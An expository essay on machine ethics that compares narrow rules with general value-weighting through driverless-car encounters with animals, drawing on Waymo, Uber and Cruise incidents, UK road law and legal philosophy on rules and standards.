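# Narrow rules and general value-weighting in machine ethics, and how each can fail on new cases

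## The problem of the next case

Machine ethics is the field in which computer scientists and philosophers try to make machines take moral considerations into account. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists programs that apply the principles of medical ethics, the laws of war and the Highway Code. All of these programs can face cases their designers did not provide for. For example, if a designer programs a driverless car to brake for a dog but not for a squirrel, those instructions don't cover a cat that runs into the road.

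Neither instruction covers a cat. If no instruction makes the car brake, it keeps going and the cat dies, so the designer has determined what happens to cats without thinking about them. The same problem will come up with a fox or a child's pet rabbit. The designer can write another instruction each time, or try to state what made the dog worth braking for and hope that this gives good answers for animals nobody has listed.

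The example is hypothetical and does not describe any company's software, but people who write about driverless cars have raised similar cases. In an article on how driverless cars should make life-or-death decisions, a writer for the car website Jalopnik supposes that most people would rather hit a squirrel than crash into a tree, then wonders about a dog or a cat. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Should a self-driving car ever run people over on purpose?*, the researcher Leon Sütfeld asks whether a car that always puts human well-being first may avoid a dog if doing so carries even the slightest chance of mildly injuring a person. Sütfeld thinks cars need a system that can make reasonable decisions in complex situations, and that categorical rules often fall short of this.

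### Rules, principles, features and weights

A *rule* is an instruction that requires a particular action whenever a stated condition holds, such as "If a dog is in the road, brake." A *principle* is a general statement of what matters, from which verdicts on many cases should follow. The principle "Spare animals where it is safe to do so" covers cats, foxes and rabbits without naming them, but someone still has to decide what counts as safe.

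A *feature* is a property of a case that the machine can register, such as an animal's size or speed. People may care most about whether an animal is somebody's pet, but a car can use that fact only if its sensors and software detect a sign of it, such as a collar or a lead held by a person.

A *weight* is a number that sets how much a feature or an outcome counts relative to others. A designer who gives one weight to the death of a cat and another to an injury to a person no longer needs to match the cat to a list, but someone still has to find the right weight for the cat's death, which is hard. The car's software scores each possible action by multiplying the weight of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, then picks the action with the least bad total. *Value-weighting* is choosing an action by adding up weighted considerations. A machine's *specification*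 is everything its designers lay down about how it should behave, whether as rules, principles, weights or training examples.

The philosopher James Moor called a machine an implicit ethical agent if it avoids bad outcomes only because its programmers built it that way, and an explicit ethical agent if it represents ethical considerations and reasons with them. Zhong and colleagues give a cash machine as an example of an implicit agent. It behaves honestly in that it pays out the right sum, but the need for honesty is encoded nowhere in it. Similarly, a car with only the dog rule spares dogs without representing why a dog is worth sparing.

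### Where the ethics comes from

Researchers usually sort approaches to machine ethics by who or what supplies the ethics. Allen, Smit and Wallach set out this division in *Artificial morality* (2005). In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a review of 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues call it the most influential scheme in the field.

In a *top-down* approach, the designer states the ethics and the machine applies it. The dog rule, a principle about sparing animals, and weights that a designer picks by hand are all top-down. Tolmeijer and colleagues count predictability as the advantage, since the machine follows guidelines that people fixed beforehand. But human moral knowledge rarely exists in the detailed form that a program needs, so somebody has to interpret it first and may lose or distort part of it.

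In a *bottom-up* approach, the machine learns from examples. The designer might collect ten thousand road scenes, each with a human verdict on whether the car should have braked, and let a learning program find a pattern that reproduces the verdicts. This spares the designer from explaining why a dog matters, but nobody can be sure what the program has learned. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that it may learn the wrong rules or fail to extrapolate to cases not reflected in its training data. For example, if every dog in the scenes was on a lead, the program may have learned to brake for leads and might not brake for a dog without one.

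*Hybrid* approaches combine the two. A designer could forbid any manoeuvre that seriously endangers a pedestrian and let the car learn the rest from examples. Zhong and colleagues concede that whether a given system counts as bottom-up or hybrid depends partly on who classifies it.

The distinction between "top-down" and "bottom-up" systems is separate from the distinction between rules and weights. A designer can set weights by hand or have a machine learn them. A learning program can also end up with something that works just like a narrow rule, as the example of the dogs on leads shows, so training on examples doesn't guarantee that a system has learned anything general.

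### One road, two situations

Using the same scene for each approach makes them easier to compare. A car is driving along a street when an animal appears ahead. If the car continues, it kills the animal. If it brakes hard, there is a 0.001 chance of injuring a person, for instance because a driver following too closely hits it from behind. If it swerves, the chance is 0.02. In situation A, the car has enough room to stop in time by braking. In situation B it does not, and only swerving saves the animal.

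| Action | Chance of injuring a person | The animal in situation A | The animal in situation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | dies | dies |
| Brake hard | 0.001 | lives | dies |
| Swerve | 0.02 | lives | lives |

The figures are invented for illustration. The zero in the first row is also a simplification, because it assumes an animal too small for a collision to endanger anyone in the car. Hitting a moose would endanger them. But the risk from stopping is realistic. In *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*, Popa (2026) mentions two Teslas that came to a complete stop in American traffic lanes in October 2025. Other traffic hit them from behind, and both crashes were fatal.

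Over a thousand encounters of type A, a car that always brakes saves a thousand animals and injures one person on average. Over a thousand of type B, a car that always swerves saves the same number of animals but injures twenty people. Someone could reasonably accept the first trade-off and refuse the second for the same animal, so the species alone cannot settle what the car should do. In situation B, the instruction "brake for a dog" even produces the worst available result, because the dog dies anyway and a person is put at risk for nothing.

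### What Waymo has said about animals

Iyad Rahwan, who researches the ethics of self-driving cars, complained to The Christian Science Monitor that people spend too much effort looking for the correct answer to rare dilemmas. That is a fair complaint about the stock puzzle in which a car must choose between two groups of pedestrians, but animals in the road are common. The Independent's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco* cites an estimate that cars hit 5.4 million cats every year. Any company that puts driverless cars on ordinary streets will end up with a policy, written or not, on animals.

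The fullest public statement of such a policy comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car subsidiary. For the Wall Street Journal article *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, Berk (2024) asked David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, about animals. Margines said that Waymo's cars manoeuvre to avoid large animals, giving priority to "reducing injury-causing potential" for humans. For small animals, such as chipmunks and birds, he said the software takes into account that braking or evasive action can itself be dangerous with "some classes of foreign objects".

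Both halves of this concern danger to people. A deer matters because it can come through the windscreen, and a chipmunk does not justify the risk of a sudden stop. Margines did not mention the value of the animal's own life. The word "classes" also suggests that the decision depends partly on the animal's label, much as it does with "dog" and "squirrel" in the example. That may be reading too much into a remark to a newspaper, and Waymo's actual specification is presumably much more detailed. Berk went on to ask how the equation might change for midsize animals such as porcupines and foxes, or for animals that might be pets, and reported no answer from Waymo.

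The bioethicist Peter Singer did offer one in the same article. He wants the goal to be minimising harm to all animals, human and nonhuman, but worries that programmers will be "speciesist", or biased towards humans and their companion animals. As a pragmatist, he would still take that compromise over no concern for animals at all. His worry has some basis in the field, since the definition of machine ethics that Tolmeijer and colleagues quote covers behaviour towards human users and other machines but not animals.

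### Failing to detect an animal and deciding not to brake

In the autumn of 2025 Waymo's cars killed two pets in San Francisco within five weeks. Little of the evidence about these deaths concerns what the cars' software counts as worth saving. Berk lists the stages that a driverless car's software goes through to avoid a pedestrian: perception, classification, prediction and path planning. A fault at any stage can kill an animal. The software applies rules and weights about an animal's worth only towards the end, when it chooses a path, and it relies on the results of the earlier stages, so if it has misclassified a cat as a squirrel, it applies the rule for squirrels.

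The first to die was KitKat, a tabby who lived in a shop on 16th Street and was fairly well known locally. Shortly before midnight on 27 October, a Waymo car stopped outside to pick up passengers, KitKat went underneath it, and the car ran over him as it left. Waymo first said that the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". But security footage later showed that KitKat had been under the car for about 25 seconds and that a woman had crouched by the front tyre trying to get him out, the news site Mission Local (2025) reported. She backed off, and within seconds the car drove away.

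In The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), a Waymo spokeswoman confirmed that the cars have no sensors underneath, which explains why the car could not detect the cat when it pulled out. This is not a full explanation, because witnesses told Mission Local that KitKat had first sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, blames a lack of "object permanence", the understanding that things still exist when out of view. Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat*, a newsletter essay, gives a slightly different account, in which the software infers what is beside and beneath the car from earlier observations and sometimes infers wrongly. Waymo did not respond when Mission Local asked for the car's video, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth. A human driver might well have taken the woman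 crouching there as a warning, but Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automotive technology, told The New York Times that the car probably could not.

On any of these accounts, a stricter rule would have made no difference. A car programmed never to drive over a cat would still have run over KitKat, because its software would not have registered that a cat was there when the car moved.

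In the second case, at about eight in the evening on 30 November, another Waymo car hit a small, unleashed dog in the Western Addition neighbourhood. A passenger estimated that the dog weighed 20 to 30 pounds, according to Mission Local reporter Kelly Waldron, and its family later had it put down. Waymo stated that its vehicle had "made contact" with the dog. The car may never have detected the dog, may have detected it too late to stop, or may have detected it in good time but rated a hard stop as the greater danger. Only the last would be a decision about what a dog is worth, and the public record does not show which happened. The passenger was not sure that a human driver would have avoided the dog.

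Changing Lanes mentions an earlier death, that of a small dog in May 2023, which Waymo described to California's regulators as "unavoidable". Waymo may have meant that no manoeuvre could have saved the dog. It could also have meant that a swerve would have saved the dog, but at a risk to people that the specification ruled out. In that case, "unavoidable" describes a choice made in situation B.

None of this shows that driverless cars are worse for animals than human drivers are, because the records on both are too patchy for a fair comparison. According to Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a reprint of a Daily Mail report, Waymo told federal regulators of at least nine crashes with animals between July 2025 and July 2026, six of them with domestic animals. Human drivers kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco alone.

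Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, also started a quarrel about detection in October 2026. Tesla had just moved the closing time of its driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, from 10 to 11 p.m. Musk said it had not gone later because it was still trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). Tesla's cars rely on cameras, which pick out an object by the light it reflects and its contrast with the background, and a grey kitten at night reflects little light and has little contrast. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return, so it works as well at night as during the day. Waymo's newest cars carry four lidars, six radars and 13 cameras, according to Popa. Musk has long rejected lidar and maintains that cameras can see very well in the dark with the right software (Potter, *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens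 Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*).

Within days Musk was calling Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*) and promoting an update that would let Tesla's cars detect animals at night. He said Tesla had solved the problem but, as Ghanamma points out, gave neither data nor a date. Tesla reported one animal collision over the same twelve months, in a supervised car, but its fleet is far smaller than Waymo's, which has about 4,000 vehicles. Lidar would probably help with the grey kitten, but it did not prevent KitKat's death under a car that had it.

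The Tesla story still involves a value judgement, and people made it. A car cannot take into account an animal it does not detect, so the company made the judgement in advance when it set the cars' operating hours. If Musk's explanation is complete, Tesla gave up fares after dark to spare some pets. But there may be other reasons. Potter notes that federal investigators are looking into crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software in poor visibility generally, and protecting pets is a more appealing reason to give for keeping the cars off the road at night.

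### Two ways to fail

Better sensors will prevent some of these deaths, but the designer in the original example will still face the same problem. Even if detection works perfectly and the software registers a cat of about four kilograms in time to act, what the car does next depends on its specification.

A narrow rule can fail because its condition names a kind of case but not the reason that kind matters. A rule to brake for dogs doesn't apply to a cat, so the car drives on, even though the reason for braking for the dog also holds for the cat. If the designer has generalised the rule into a principle or a set of weights, the car will have a response to the cat and to any other animal on the road. The designer would have rejected some of those responses, such as a swerve that puts a person at a one-in-fifty risk to save a pigeon. The car will carry them out as smoothly as it brakes for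 the dog, without indicating that nobody had considered the case.

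## Writing a rule for one named case

A designer who gives a car the rule "If a dog is in the road, brake" has made four decisions. The rule states two of them, the condition (a dog is in the road) and the action (braking). The other two are a classifier, which determines whether the condition holds, and a default, which is what the car does when it doesn't. These are easy to overlook because the rule leaves them out, but they determine what the car does when a cat is in the road.

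### The four parts of a rule

A *classifier* is the part of the software that sorts what the sensors register into categories. It typically produces probabilities, so the designer must choose how high a probability has to be before the car acts on it. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and the classifier rates an object ahead as 60% likely to be a dog, 30% likely to be a fox and 10% likely to be a plastic bag. The car drives on despite a 90% chance that the object is an animal, because the rule's condition mentions only dogs.

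Thresholds also come up when a car has to swerve. The transport researcher Goodall (2016) points out in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* that a car will rarely be certain it can safely cross a double yellow line. It might be 98% confident, or 99.99%. Engineers have to decide in advance how much confidence is enough, and whether a fallen pedestrian in the road calls for a different figure than a plastic bag. They need a view on how bad each kind of mistake would be to choose sensibly, even though the choice looks technical.

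The action can be wrong even when the classifier is right, as braking is in situation B.

The default covers far more cases than the rule does. In most programming languages, if the condition of an "if" instruction is false and no alternative is given, the program carries on as before, so the car keeps driving when it meets a cat. It would be about as easy to program the opposite default, in which the car brakes for any object above a certain size unless it recognises a squirrel. Cats, foxes and rabbits would then live, at least in situation A, but the car would also brake hard for plastic bags. If each hard stop had a 0.001 chance of injuring someone, a thousand stops for bags would injure one person on average and save no animals. Choosing between these defaults is a moral decision about how much risk to people a cat's life is worth, whether or not the designer notices making it.

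### When a rule misses its purpose

A rule is *over-inclusive* if it covers cases that its purpose does not, and *under-inclusive* if it misses cases that its purpose does cover. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer discussed a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy the customers. The ban keeps out a quiet guide dog but lets in many other things that annoy people. The dog rule for cars has both faults, because it makes the car brake for a dead dog but not for a cat.

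Whether these count as faults depends on what the rule is for. If the designer wanted to prevent suffering, leaving out cats was a mistake. If the aim was to spare owners grief, the rule should cover cats but perhaps not stray dogs. If the aim was to protect people in the car, which seems to be Waymo's main concern with large animals, the rule should cover deer and leave out chihuahuas. Nobody can tell from "If a dog is in the road, brake" which aim the designer had.

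Choosing the words more carefully helps only up to a point. In a 1958 essay, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he explained why the penumbra is so hard to remove. The people who ban vehicles from the park have cars and buses in mind, and they have decided that peace and quiet matters more than letting those in. They haven't decided whether it matters more than a child's fun in an electric toy car, because they never thought of one. So there may be no hidden intention to discover, and whoever has to deal with the toy car must make that choice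 for the first time.

"Dog" also has a penumbra, which includes coyotes, wolf-dog crosses, and four-legged robots. A court can hear arguments about such a case, but a car has only a second or two. Whether the car's classifier counts a coyote as a dog may depend on how somebody labelled the photographs in its training data, probably without knowing that the label might one day affect whether a car brakes.

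In a reply to Hart the same year, Lon Fuller argued that a rule can go wrong even when its wording is clear. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but a ban meant to keep the park quiet has no obvious bearing on a monument.

In Goodall's driving example, a drunk man falls in front of a driverless car, which can avoid him only by crossing a double yellow line and hitting an empty driverless car in the next lane. If the car follows the letter of the law, it stays in its lane and hits the man. The meaning of "double yellow line" is clear. But Goodall notes that people with good judgment are expected to know when to disregard the letter of the law for the sake of its spirit, and engineers have not yet dared to rely on cars to do the same.

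### A vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds

An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up spiders and beetles along with crumbs. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a design for one that spares ladybirds, which many people like and which eat aphids. Bendel presents it as a simple moral machine, meant to make the principle behind such machines easy to see.

The design uses a *decision tree*, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. The robot checks whether something is in its path, whether it is an animal and, if so, how big it is. The robot has to stop for a ladybird, which is small enough to be harmed by the suction, unlike a cat. It can then alert the owner or try to scare the animal away. Bendel also considered having the robot collect ladybirds in a separate container for the owner to release, which would avoid the need to stop but might injure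 the insects.

Bendel attaches numbered notes to the tree's branches to give the moral, economic or operational safety reasons for them. The notes don't affect what the robot does, but they would help with the problem of the missing purpose, since a programmer dealing with a new insect could look up why the ladybird mattered.

The classifier combines three methods. A colour sensor detects red or yellow, pattern recognition measures the spots, and image recognition tries to identify the whole animal. Bendel wants to combine them because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots, and the robot should usually remove it. For other insects, the more worrying error is mistaking the animal for dirt. Two of the three methods look for a ladybird's markings, so only image recognition can detect a plain brown beetle. If that fails, the robot never reaches the question about size and treats the beetle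 as dirt.

The robot spares the small animals it recognises, except for spiders, woodlice and flies, because some people vacuum specifically to remove those. Bendel admits that this exception contradicts the animal-friendly approach. It is hard to think of a principle that protects ladybirds for eating pests but not spiders, which also eat pests, other than following the owner's preferences.

That is roughly Bendel's position. He calls the moral assumptions "crude and simple" and says that buyers need not share them, since manufacturers could offer different devices or adapt one to the customer. He argues that the owner's morality is the one that counts in a home, so the designers don't need an ethics that everyone accepts. This answer is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner but works less well for a car, because the people the car might injure on a public road, and the owners of the pets it might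 kill, had no say in which version the passenger chose.

Bendel was not aiming for completeness, and some gaps are easy to find. He mentions that useful insects occasionally become a plague and people then have to act against them. A rule that makes a robot stop for every ladybird would be over-inclusive in a house overrun with them.

### Dogs but not cats in the Road Traffic Act

British law has a rule on road accidents that covers dogs but not cats. Section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 applies when an accident injures an animal, defined as a "horse, cattle, ass, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog". The driver must stop, and must either give a name and address to anyone with reasonable grounds for asking or report the accident to the police within 24 hours. As the Oxford Times points out, foxes, badgers and deer are also excluded.

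Lawmakers can write lists that cover animals they haven't thought of. Section 15 of the Protection of Animals Act 1911 names most of the animals on the 1988 list, adds cats and fowl, and then extends "domestic animal" to any other kind that is tame. A child's pet rabbit falls under that definition even if nobody in 1911 thought of rabbits. The 1988 list has no such clause.

In February 2026 the Department for Transport explained the list on a UK Parliament petition page, *Legislate to require drivers to report collisions with cats*, saying that the duty comes from the animals' status as working animals and not as pets. Judged by that purpose, the list is over-inclusive, because most dogs in Britain today are pets, and under-inclusive, because some farmers keep cats to catch mice. In a debate recorded in UK Parliament's *Road Traffic Collisions Involving Cats* (2023), the MP Rehman Chishti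 argued that the law should aim to relieve pain and suffering, whatever the animal. By that standard the list misses cats, foxes and deer.

The wording of the Act fits the government's account better. Section 170 refers to "damage" to an animal and lists animals between other vehicles and roadside property. Exchanging names and addresses would help an owner claim compensation, but it doesn't help get an injured animal to a vet.

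James Daly, another MP in the 2023 debate, called the change one of the easiest legislative exercises of that Parliament, since it meant adding the word "cat". Adding it would give cats and dogs equal treatment, but a driver could still stop, leave the injured cat where it lay and report the accident some hours later. Chishti's purpose requires changing what drivers must do as well as which animals the law lists. The 2026 petition asked for more, including that drivers check the cat and take responsibility for seeking help.

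No attempt to change the list of animals in section 170 has succeeded so far. The Oxford Times reported that a private member's bill on cats had received its first reading. A petition with 102,436 signatures led to the 2023 debate, and Parallel Parliament's *Roads* (2026) records that the government said in May 2026 it had no plans to amend the section. The newer petition, with 189,192 signatures, led to another debate on 26 October 2026. In *My Week In Parliament*, the MP Arthur (2026) reports having urged the government during that debate to review the law. But UK Parliament's *Why are MPs debating requirements to report road traffic collisions involving cats?* explains that MPs do not vote on a petition's request at the end of such a debate. Lawmakers have amended other parts of section 170 since 1988, for example to cover public places other than roads, but have not changed the list of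 animals.

The government has practical reasons for its refusal. Richard Holden, then a transport minister, said in the 2023 debate that drivers may not notice they have hit a cat, that stopping to check on a small animal can be hazardous, and that the duty would be difficult to enforce. In 2021, 348 reported collisions directly involved both an animal and a person. Holden warned that adding cats might bring in hundreds of thousands of reports a year, based on figures from the pet insurer Petplan.

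These arguments are mostly about human drivers. A driverless car that registers a collision could report it automatically, without anyone having to get out. If a designer copied the list from section 170 into the car's software, the car would not report hitting a cat, even though most of the reasons for leaving cats off the list no longer applied.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's software had no suitable provision for a person crossing the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

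Unlike the Waymo car that killed KitKat, this car had detected what was in front of it. Its sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which left plenty of time to stop. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her first as a vehicle and then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle".

The software used these labels to predict where objects would go. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. In the NTSB's words, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was and disregarded it unless it was already in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its movement, so it repeatedly discarded the evidence that Herzberg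 was walking steadily across the road.

Uber's automated driving system detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent emergency stops over false alarms.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. An attentive operator might well have prevented the death, so the gap in the software was not the only cause. But the gap shows that narrow rules can miss ordinary cases as well as exotic ones, since people cross roads away from crosswalks every day and Uber's engineers must have seen it happen many times. The default for "other" also shows that a choice that looks minor can have serious consequences. Somebody had to decide how the software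 would treat an object it couldn't identify, and treating it as stationary was dangerous.

### When a narrow rule is the better choice

Working out what a broader instruction requires in each situation also has costs. The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule in his sense, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a *standard*, a looser instruction. Kaplow distinguishes them by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, whereas a court does it for a standard afterwards, so drivers have to predict what the court would say. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, and standards usually cost more each time someone applies them.

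In a simplified version of the argument, let *F* be the extra cost of writing the rule, *r* the cost of applying the rule to one case and *s* the cost of applying the standard to one case. Over *n* cases, the rule is cheaper if *F* + *nr* < *ns*, or when *n* > *F*/(*s* − *r*). To use invented figures, suppose a good rule for dogs requires $100,000 of research, and each case costs $10 to settle under the rule and $60 under the standard. The rule is then cheaper if there are more than 2,000 cases.

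Whether a rule is worth writing depends on how often the same kind of case recurs. Accidents are common, but Kaplow points out that many kinds of accident are rare. A complete set of rules for them would be expensive to write, and most of the rules would never apply to any case. This is a reason to leave negligence law as a standard. Cars hit cats often enough that a rule for cats is clearly worth writing, but a rule for pet tortoises probably isn't. Driverless cars strengthen the case for rules, because a company writes a rule once and then uses it in thousands of vehicles.

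Precise rules also change who has to work out what the law requires. Under a vague law, drivers have to guess or hire lawyers. Under a precise one, they still have to learn the rule, and many don't. GB News' *Drivers issued urgent Highway Code warning* reports figures on section 170 from the AA, a British motoring organisation. While 79% of drivers knew they had to report hitting a horse, almost half did not know they had to report hitting a goat. In the AA's *Reporting animal collisions 2025* (2025), 6% of drivers thought the duty covered hedgehogs.

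A car can store the whole list, including the goats, but it can't get a lawyer's advice on how to apply a standard. If it can't work out an answer in the time available, a person has to do so afterwards, when the animal may already be dead.

Kaplow also warns against comparing a simple rule with a complex standard. A rule can be as detailed as its writer chooses, so much of the over- and under-inclusiveness that people blame on rules comes from their simplicity. A designer could write a rule that covers every known species at every speed and distance, although long lists of exceptions cause other problems.

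The AI company Anthropic uses other criteria for its language model Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues generally favour good judgment over strict rules, partly because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. But they think clear rules make the most sense when errors are so serious that predicting and checking the model's behaviour becomes critical, when its judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate it.

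The first criterion supports firm rules about endangering people more strongly than firm rules about dogs. The second criterion applies to KitKat's death. A crude rule about people, such as "Do not move off for a minute after someone has crouched beside a wheel", might have prevented it, whereas a rule about cats would not have. To follow the rule about people, the car would have to detect the person but not infer why anyone would crouch there.

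People try to talk language models out of refusing things, and a firm rule makes them less likely to succeed. Cars don't face this kind of persuasion, but a firm rule makes another kind of manipulation possible, because anyone who knows that a car always brakes for dogs can stop it with a stuffed toy.

The philosophical case for top-down approaches also relies on predictability, as well as on *scrutability*, which means that people can find out how a machine reached its decision. Designers who write the decision procedure themselves can more easily predict what the machine will do and, after an accident, trace which step was at fault. Both are harder with a learning program that keeps revising its own procedure. Predictability here doesn't require anyone to foresee each action. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its individual moves, but they had good reason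 to expect moves that led towards a win. A narrow rule makes individual actions predictable too, since anyone who reads the dog rule can tell what the car will do once it has classified something as a dog.

One objection to top-down approaches is that nobody knows which ethical theory is true. Defenders answer that people act on their moral beliefs without certainty all the time, and that a designer mainly needs principles people can agree on. Another objection is that a theory such as utilitarianism, which requires the action that produces the most well-being overall, may demand more calculation than a machine can manage. The machine could instead follow rules of thumb that usually give the same answer as the theory. But the more often the answers differ, the less the theory helps anyone predict what the machine will do.

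A harder objection draws on *Being Virtuous and Doing the Right Thing* (2004), in which the philosopher Julia Annas criticised the idea that an ethical theory should tell people what to do the way a computer manual does. A doctor deciding which of several patients to treat first has many things to consider. Most people would want the doctor to rely on experience and judgment, and would be uneasy if the doctor looked up the answer. It is hard to see why a manual should be good enough for a machine if it is not good enough for the doctor.

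Defenders of top-down approaches can accept this for difficult decisions and still recommend those approaches where the right answers are fairly uncontroversial. They argue that top-down design is better in those cases because it is predictable and open to scrutiny, and that people can keep the difficult decisions for themselves. This seems right for a machine that can pass a case to a person and wait. Braking for a dog on an empty road is hardly controversial, so a narrow rule handles it well. But a car with two seconds to react to a fox can't wait for a person to decide, so its designer has to choose a response beforehand, even if that response is only the default.

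## Adding exceptions as new cases arise

A designer who has written a rule for dogs will soon hear of a case that the rule handles badly. The easiest response is a *patch*, a rule or exception added after a particular case has gone wrong.

Suppose the car runs over a cat in its first week. The designer adds "If a cat is in the road, brake." A month later it kills a fox, and the designer adds foxes. Then a guide dog leads a blind woman across a street. The car brakes, but it moves off as soon as the dog is out of its path and nearly hits the woman. The designer adds "If a dog in a guide harness is in the road, stop and wait until the road is clear." Later, the car brakes hard for a stray dog on a motorway and a lorry runs into the back of it. The designer adds "On a motorway, do not brake hard for an animal."

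Each patch would have helped in the case that prompted it, but patches can conflict in a new case. Suppose a car breaks down on a motorway and a blind passenger gets out with a guide dog. The next driverless car to arrive detects the dog and its harness, but not the passenger, who is hidden behind the broken-down car. The guide-dog patch requires it to stop, and the motorway patch forbids it to brake hard. The list has no rule for choosing between them, and it still doesn't cover some animals, such as pet rabbits.

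Adding exceptions to a rule can fail because there are too many kinds of situation to list (coverage), because the exceptions conflict with one another (interaction), or because a system that pursues a goal finds a way around them (search). A driving rule mostly faces problems of coverage and interaction. Search is mainly a problem with systems that look through a huge number of options for the best way to achieve a goal.

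### Coverage

Suppose the designer describes every situation by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the animal is a dog, whether it wears a harness, whether the road is a motorway, and whether another vehicle is close behind. Ten features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of situation. An eleventh doubles that, and twenty give more than a million. Some combinations never occur, such as a fox in a guide harness, but the rest are still far more than anyone will examine one at a time.

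One rule can cover many kinds of situation, so the designer doesn't need 1,024 rules. A rule that mentions *k* of the ten features covers 2¹⁰⁻ᵏ kinds of situation. "If a dog is in the road, brake" mentions one feature and covers 512. The guide-dog patch mentions two and covers 256. A patch that describes an incident by all ten features covers only that kind of situation.

A patch limited to situations much like the incident is unlikely to do harm elsewhere, but it does little for the next case. Broadening it helps in more cases, but then it also applies to situations that nobody has examined. For example, the designer wrote the motorway patch after a crash involving one stray dog, and it covers 512 kinds of situation.

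The remaining cases take longer to turn up than one might expect. Suppose 200 rare kinds of situation each make up one in 10,000 encounters with animals. After 10,000 encounters, each kind still has a (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 37%, of never having occurred, so about 74 of the 200 would be missing from the designer's records. The car would look well tested, since fewer than one encounter in a hundred would be of a new kind. But a large fleet has many encounters, and about 74 of the next 10,000 would be of the missing kinds.

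Waymo's record looks much like this. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation into hundreds of incidents in which the company's cars allegedly entered construction zones, drove into flooded streets or got in the way of emergency services. Many of the cars also froze during a power cut across San Francisco. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles over flooding and restricted service in severe weather. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that the company then issued the construction-zone recall in June, after several cars had driven past ramp closures. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) says the cars meet situations they have "no script to handle". Waymo told CNN that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, which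 may well be true, but the total can still be large.

The most serious known case of this sort involved Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

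Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But it is extremely dangerous when a person is under the car. In its recall filing that November, Cruise said the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed still. An engineering review Cruise commissioned found that one of the car's cameras had captured the woman's legs, but the software did not classify or track her. Better perception might have prevented the dragging, as might a more cautious default, such as staying still after any collision with a person until somebody has checked under the car.

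California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay stopped after a collision like this one. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

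A test driver would be unlikely to come across something that rare, but a big fleet would. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025, it estimated that the company's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, an event that happens once every 10 million miles would come up about every five weeks, and one that happens once every 100 million miles about once a year.

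### Interaction

A list of twenty exceptions contains 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and somebody has to check them for conflicts. Two exceptions conflict only if both can apply at once and they call for different actions, which isn't true of most pairs. The exceptions for cats and foxes, for example, never conflict because both make the car brake. Adding a twenty-first exception creates twenty more pairs to check.

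One way to handle conflicts is to treat the rules as *defeasible*, so that each applies unless a stronger rule defeats it. "If a dog is in the road, brake" then stays on the list unchanged, and the motorway patch defeats it on motorways. For any two rules that conflict, the system needs a *priority* that determines which one applies.

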